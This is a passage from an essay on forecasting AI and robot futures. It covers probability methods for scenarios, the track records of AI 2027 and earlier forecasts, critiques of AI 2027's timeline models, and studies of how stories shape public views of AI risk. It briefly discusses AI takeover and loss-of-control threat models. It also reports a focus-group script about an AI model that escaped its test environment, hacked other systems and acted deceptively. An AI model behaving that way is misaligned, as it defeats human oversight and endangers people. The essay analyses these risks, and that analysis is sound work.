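Dividing an event into its parts has a related effect, which Tversky and Derek Koehler call unpacking. For *Support Theory* (1994), they asked 120 Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death had various causes:

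| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum when judged in parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% (heart disease 22, cancer 18, other 33) | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% (accident 32, homicide 10, other 11) | 8% |

Unpacking moved the estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural deaths further from it. Dividing "people lose control of the robots" into a takeover, a coup, a hijacking and a gradual decline would probably raise a reader's estimate as well. The higher estimate could be more accurate or less accurate, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

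### Ten steps at 80 percent

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the whole story has a 35 percent chance, but at 70 percent per step it has less than 3 percent. Two people who disagree modestly about every step can therefore reach overall estimates that differ more than tenfold.

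This method can also produce numbers that are too low. A sceptic might list "robots can build a chip factory", "robots can run a mine" and "robots can repair a power station" as three steps and give each a 50 percent chance, which makes the chance of all three 12.5 percent if the steps are unrelated. But if robots had already built a chip factory, the other two steps would be much more likely. If each of those then had a 90 percent chance, the chance of all three would be about 40 percent.

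### Many stories with the same ending

An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it, because other stories may end the same way. *AI 2027*, for example, had to give its misaligned AI particular goals, and Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors put the chance of these goals at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. An AI with different misaligned goals might take control in much the same way. Specifying the goals therefore makes the story much less likely to come true exactly as written, but hardly changes the chance of a takeover.

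A scenario that always takes the most likely next step will be unrealistically quiet. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but it has an 84 percent chance of happening at least once in five years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have too few shocks, though adding more would have made it easier to criticise.

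To estimate the chance of an outcome, a forecaster can divide the future into branches that don't overlap, estimate the chance of the outcome in each, and add up the results. Here are some invented numbers for the outcome "a billion working robots by 2050":

| Branch | Chance of branch | Chance of a billion robots in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do most factory work by 2035, and AI runs the expansion | 20% | 90% | 18% |
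| Robots can do most factory work by 2035, and people run the expansion | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Robots can do it between 2036 and 2045 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Robots can't do it by 2045 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **42%** |

The largest contribution from any one branch is 18 percent, but the outcome has a 42 percent chance. Proving the first branch impossible would not show that a billion robots were unlikely, because its 20 percent would have to be redistributed among the other branches.

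The probabilities of different branches can be added only if the branches don't overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15 percent chance to gradual loss of control and a 10 percent chance to a takeover by AI. If there is a 5 percent chance that both happen, perhaps because people who have already lost influence can't resist a takeover, the chance of at least one is 20 percent, not 25. Similarly, a future in which governments sign a treaty, abandon it in 2034 and then lose control should be counted once, not under both "treaty" and "race".

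### Moravec's robots

The oldest of these forecasts has had more than 25 years to go wrong. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots and compared each to an animal:

| Generation | Date | Expected ability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Does many kinds of chores by following programs | Late: in 2010 household robots were mostly vacuum cleaners |
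| Mouse | 2020 | Learns from experience on the job | Late: mostly in laboratories in 2020, now entering commercial use |
| Monkey | 2030 | Rehearses actions in a mental model of the world | Possibly on time: developers already train robots in world models |
| Human | 2040 | Reasons about what it is doing | Early in software, but not in a body with human skills |

Moravec expected machines to reason only after they could move and learn, but reasoning came first, in machines with no bodies. He thought a computer would need to perform about 100 trillion instructions a second to match a brain, and Nvidia was selling single chips with roughly that speed in 2017, if low-precision arithmetic counts. So slow computers can't explain why robots with the abilities of a lizard or a mouse were late. A lack of training data and good hands is a better explanation.

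### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is mainly about software, and it did much better. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong, though the totals printed in the post are too low for the last two groups. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024.

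Some of the errors were predictions that events would happen later than they did. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States limited chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. But the expected flood of AI propaganda didn't arrive. Kokotajlo says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he was never confident that every detail would happen.

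This record deserves some weight, but it is one story by one author, and people remember it partly because it did well. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later criticised the story to show one they had written that year with as much detail and fewer mistakes. That is a fair reply to critics who claim in hindsight that they could have predicted better. But it can't rule out luck, since most people who wrote bad forecasts in 2021 have no reason to bring them up.

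### AI 2027 so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By August, with more data, they and a colleague put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are some of the results:

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
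| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of other American companies | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| AI becomes an expert hacker in early 2027 | About a year early |

*AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, but 10 of those were only "on track" and could still fail.

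Lifland and Kokotajlo use the score to correct their forecasts. If events keep moving at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an AI that can replace a leading company's programmers arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028. The correction works only while events roughly follow the scenario's path. A single percentage can't represent a departure from that path, such as China's failure to merge its projects.

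Other forecasters mostly did worse. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. Experts also expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

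Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated revenue. The largest company in its scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The surprises have been in what software can do and how much customers pay for it.

None of the results in the table concerns robots. The scenario's first firm robot figure is a million a month at the end of 2028, so its good record so far is almost no evidence about its factories. The record of robot forecasts is mixed. The early generations of robots that Moravec predicted came late, and Brooks's list shows how badly optimists did on driverless cars, but humanoid shipments in 2026 beat Morgan Stanley's forecasts twice. Those shipments are mostly entertainers and research machines,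 so they don't yet show that forecasters have been too pessimistic about useful robots.

### What critics found in the models

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model and found serious problems. It measures AI by the length of task that it can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. In one version, the first doubling of that length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then:

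**4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months**

Growth reaches infinity in a finite time if each doubling is faster than the last, as with the robot factories. In this model, AI can do infinitely long tasks after 45 months, whatever length of task it starts with. When one reader changed the starting point from 15-minute tasks to 15-nanosecond tasks, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

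titotal also fitted two curves to the same data, which had only 11 points. Both fitted well. By 2030 one gave infinitely long tasks and the other gave tasks of a few months. A graph that the authors had shared as an illustration of their forecast turned out not to come from the model at all.

The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that some important influences on AI progress have no good data, and that leaving them out would be worse than guessing. This is reasonable, but it means readers should treat the model as the authors' judgement expressed in equations. Lifland seems to have done so himself. The model's central date was December 2028, but his own was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to correct.

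Their newer method is easier to check, because anyone who disagrees can see which number to change. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts this at a factor of two, so the gain (the speed-up minus one) is 1. He thinks the gain doubles every five months and that AI could replace the programmers at a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. But if the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, reaching 19 would take nearly nine doublings, until 2030.

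A newer criticism concerns what the benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. With an 80 percent success rate, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* projection were more than 100 times too long. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 4.5 months each. Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

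The gap suggests that progress on tidy tasks overstates progress on messy ones. A similar gap appears in robots such as Dyna's, which did better in the company's own tests than at a new customer's site. The revenue figures still matter, since customers are clearly paying for something useful.

Sound reasoning can also lead to the wrong date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used the growth of computing power to estimate when AGI would arrive. Most of the report's disputed assumptions held up, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. If forecasters can be that wrong about software after getting the main cause right, the dates in robot scenarios should have even wider margins of error.

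### One story or several?

Governments usually prefer sets of scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five, ranging from "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and does little harm, to "Take-Off", where misaligned systems pose severe risks. An earlier set began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the ones that didn't make sense, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The new set uses much the same method with six uncertainties.

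A set of scenarios makes readers less likely to mistake any one of them for a forecast. Officials can also test a policy against all five, and a retraining scheme that works only in "Slow Burn" is probably a poor investment. But the office gives no likelihoods, so nobody can add up the scenarios' chances. It also expects reality to mix elements of several scenarios, so it would be hard to show in 2030 that the set had been wrong. *AI 2027* would be much easier to prove wrong, which makes it more useful for learning who forecasts well.

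Sets of scenarios have hidden assumptions too. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* starts from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. One rule removes 64 of these on the grounds that, without a treaty, no developer can be a year ahead of all others while America leads China by less than a year. This assumes that the leading developer is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead, America's lead would also be "less than a year", so the rule, read literally, removes futures in which China is clearly ahead.

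Neither set is much help with robots. The British office sorts its scenarios by how AI compares with people at cognitive tasks, and none of CFG's nine questions is about machines in the physical world. Two futures with equally capable AI would look the same on those measures even if one had a million robots and the other had a billion.

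## What detailed scenarios do to public understanding of risk

Far more people have come across *AI 2027* than have checked its models. AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's web page in the first few weeks, and 166,000 people watched one long interview about it. Video versions have since had millions of views, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that made one of them. The response to *AI 2040* came largely from people who already wrote about AI. They argued over whether China would sign the treaty and whether the economic forecasts were believable.

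Someone who visits a web page may not read the story, let alone change their mind. The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and was worried. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites this interview in arguing that people mostly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI in an emergency, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. In the scenario, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for much the same reason, and almost everyone dies. Vance may well have held his view about China before he read the scenario.

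The authors didn't expect public priorities to change much. They predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, though they noted that climate change had recently scored 1 percent.

### Headlines, stories and arguments

No published experiment appears to have tested how *AI 2027* or any other step-by-step account of a robot build-up affects readers. The closest evidence comes from studies of shorter messages about AI and of stories about other risks.

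Even headlines have some effect on how people judge AI risk. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, these participants rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe of that kind about a quarter of a point higher than people who saw no headlines. Their concern about present harms such as bias and job losses did not consistently fall, and it remained greater than their concern about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't settle whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention.

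Stories seem to raise slightly more concern about AI risks than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people each read a short account of an AI risk that either followed a single victim or gave figures for many. Both kinds raised concern, but the accounts of single victims raised slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one set in the future, so a story can affect readers even if the events in it haven't happened.

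In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI system help people write stories about their own lives after a cut in science funding (1,007 participants) or a cyberattack on satellites (894 participants). Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated. Writing these stories made the risks feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the risk feels closer to the average writer than to about 64 percent of the readers.

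Their policy views changed less predictably. Compared with readers, writers became much more supportive of satellite security (0.54 standard deviations) but only slightly more supportive of science funding (0.16). The science funding result is also harder to interpret because the writers described a long wait for a doctor, while the readers had a story about a girl whose cancer was cured. A similar system could ask warehouse workers to imagine their jobs in 2032. This might make robots feel personally relevant to the workers, but it wouldn't help them judge whether robots would be ready by then.

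The medium may matter as much as the story. The review *Vaccine communication* reports a meta-analysis that found stories about health had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories changed attitudes and behaviour, while printed ones had no significant effect. If the same were true of stories about AI, the videos about *AI 2027* would have influenced people more than its text. Stories can also be no more effective than plain information, as *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility* found among Dutch medical students.

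Plain arguments can also change people's views of risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 audience members. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 51 to 57 percent. Estimates from people who knew little about the subject rose by 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is what one would expect if a single presentation matters most to people who haven't heard the arguments.

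*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes the test most like an AI race scenario, an experiment with only 42 people from a LessWrong chat channel. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining the crisis may have made them expect more cooperation between the two countries. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be evidence against the fear that race stories make races more likely.

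### What people are willing to act on

Campaigners care less about what people believe than about whether they will sign a petition or call a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly between messages on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The study measured which messages people preferred and didn't test whether the messages changed their beliefs. One of the weakest messages was a very short story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, so presenting a theme as a story isn't enough to make people prefer it.

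Trippenbach and colleagues think people find the later chapters of *AI 2027* unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth. This problem is especially serious for robot scenarios, because most of the machines appear in the last few years. To counter it, the 80,000 Hours video reminds viewers of March 2020, when COVID infections went from hundreds to millions within weeks.

A real event may do more than a better story to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk and other technology executives failed to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second, the script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved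 deceptively. Participants then found future dangers much more plausible. The script had changed in other ways too, and focus groups are small. Participants in the first round had supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for regulation.

### "The Day After"

The best-studied example of a frightening scenario is *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas. More than 80 million Americans watched it in November 1983. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people had long pictured nuclear war as total destruction and didn't expect to survive it. Respondents in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear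 war and did nothing about it, and there was no sign that they thought their actions would make a difference.

Two surveys of the film's effects seem to disagree. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, and no new protest movement followed. The one surprise was a patriotic rally in opinion that helped President Reagan. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) interviewed the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, they thought about nuclear war more and felt less able to help prevent it, but they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had watched.

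Much of the disagreement probably arose because the teams measured different things at different times. People can become more anxious about a war without changing their minds about missiles. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who hadn't seen the film, which suggests that the weeks of publicity had their own effect. A survey on the night of the broadcast would have missed that effect. Neither survey provides much evidence that people acted on their intentions.

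The film may have had its greatest effect on Reagan, who watched it about a month before it aired. In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) partly credits it with a sharp change in Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union, though other alarming events that autumn make the film's influence hard to judge. Reagan wrote in his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, that the film left him "greatly depressed" and convinced him of the need for both a deterrent and an effort to prevent nuclear war. An opponent of nuclear weapons could have concluded from the same film that the deterrent was the problem.

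### Robots as images

A robot is much easier to picture than a misaligned goal in a data centre. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make advanced AI easy to talk about, but the easiest danger to discuss may not be the greatest. In *AI 2027*, people lose control before the AI has any robots of its own. A reader who remembered only the robot factories might feel safe until they opened, when it would already be too late. Max Harms, a mostly sympathetic critic quoted by AI Futures Project, thought the scenario overemphasised humanoid robots.

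Robots also remind people of films. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and heroic rescues make AI takeover seem like a subject for superhero films. The focus groups give some reason to doubt this, because participants in the second round took the danger more seriously than the first round had, even though they brought up *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script included an acknowledgement that the risk sounded like Hollywood, followed by a real example. The example involved software with no body, so it also countered the idea that AI needs robots to do harm.

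Describing AI as if it were a person may affect public opinion less than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. The wording made little difference to their opinions. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they also became more worried about losing control of AI. The study did not test whether a machine with a face and hands has an effect that wording doesn't.

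The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* shows how an image can be accurate in one way and misleading in another. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made it with Stuart Russell to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It opens with an executive at a product launch demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students.

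Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, accepted that such a drone was technically possible but rejected much of the film's plot, which requires governments to mass-produce the drones for killing on a huge scale, terrorists to obtain them, and nobody to develop a good defence. The war in Ukraine has since supported both sides of this argument. Small, cheap drones have become its main weapon, but armies have also found defences, including nets hung over roads. *Slaughterbots* helped people imagine the weapon while making it easy to forget the possible defences.

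The drones in the film also do exactly what their owners want. The film is a useful warning about misuse, but someone who learned about AI risk from it might conclude that the solution is to keep robots away from terrorists. That wouldn't help against a misaligned AI that governments had put in charge of their factories.

### The date in the title

The title *AI 2027* contains a date but no probability. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the web page explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. AI Futures Project attributes the gap partly to possible shocks, such as a market crash or a war over Taiwan, that were each too unlikely to include in the story.

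The story itself made the misunderstanding easier. Its text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the pace of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", and adds that it could be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, that year's progress would take until the end of 2031. Few people who learn about the scenario second-hand will hear of that range. The 80,000 Hours video tells viewers that the scenario predicts human extinction "unless we make different choices".

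If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, some people will probably dismiss the next warning, even if the authors always thought a later date was more likely than not. Others may believe the date and give up, as people seem partly to have done after watching *The Day After*. For example, a student who expects to die in 2030 has little reason to train as a safety researcher.

Companies selling robots can use the same techniques. A launch event, like a scenario, has dates, large numbers and machines that seem almost ready. It is much easier to repeat Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040 than to picture the factory output it would require. Audiences can resist such claims, though. The focus groups also heard an optimistic script about AI, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Investors who hope to profit may be easier to convince.

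Writers have several ways to reduce these costs, though hardly any evidence about which ones work:

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give odds alongside the story | Readers take one possible future for a forecast | Partly tested: in health research described in *Vaccine communication*, a story with statistics raised perceived risk more than either alone |
| Write several endings | Fatalism | *AI 2027* has two, but nobody appears to have tested their effect |
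| Publish dated corrections | Loss of trust when a date passes | AI Futures Project does this, with no test of its effect on readers |
| Bet on the predictions | Exaggeration that costs the writer nothing | AI Futures Project has made bets, also with no such test |
| Include a real incident | Dismissal as science fiction | Focus groups only |

The health result shows that adding statistics can make a message more alarming, but not that it makes people's estimates more accurate. Numbers can also have the opposite of the intended effect, as a static chart did in *Narrative visualizations* when researchers tried to show people who planned to share Thanksgiving dinner in 2020 how their risk of catching COVID added up.

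In one of the bets, Jan Kulveit will pay the authors $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. Those terms favour Kulveit only if the chance of such accuracy is below one in nine. A reader who knows nothing about AI can tell from this that an informed critic was very confident the new scenario would be less accurate.

Researchers could test a robot scenario's effect on readers directly and fairly cheaply by giving one group the story, another the same claims as a plain list with odds, and a third an unrelated text. They could then ask when production might reach a million robots a month, how likely that was, and what an AI could do without robots. The answers would show whether readers had learned anything from the story or only become worried. If one of the story's predicted events didn't happen by its date, asking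 again would show whether the missed date makes people ignore the rest.
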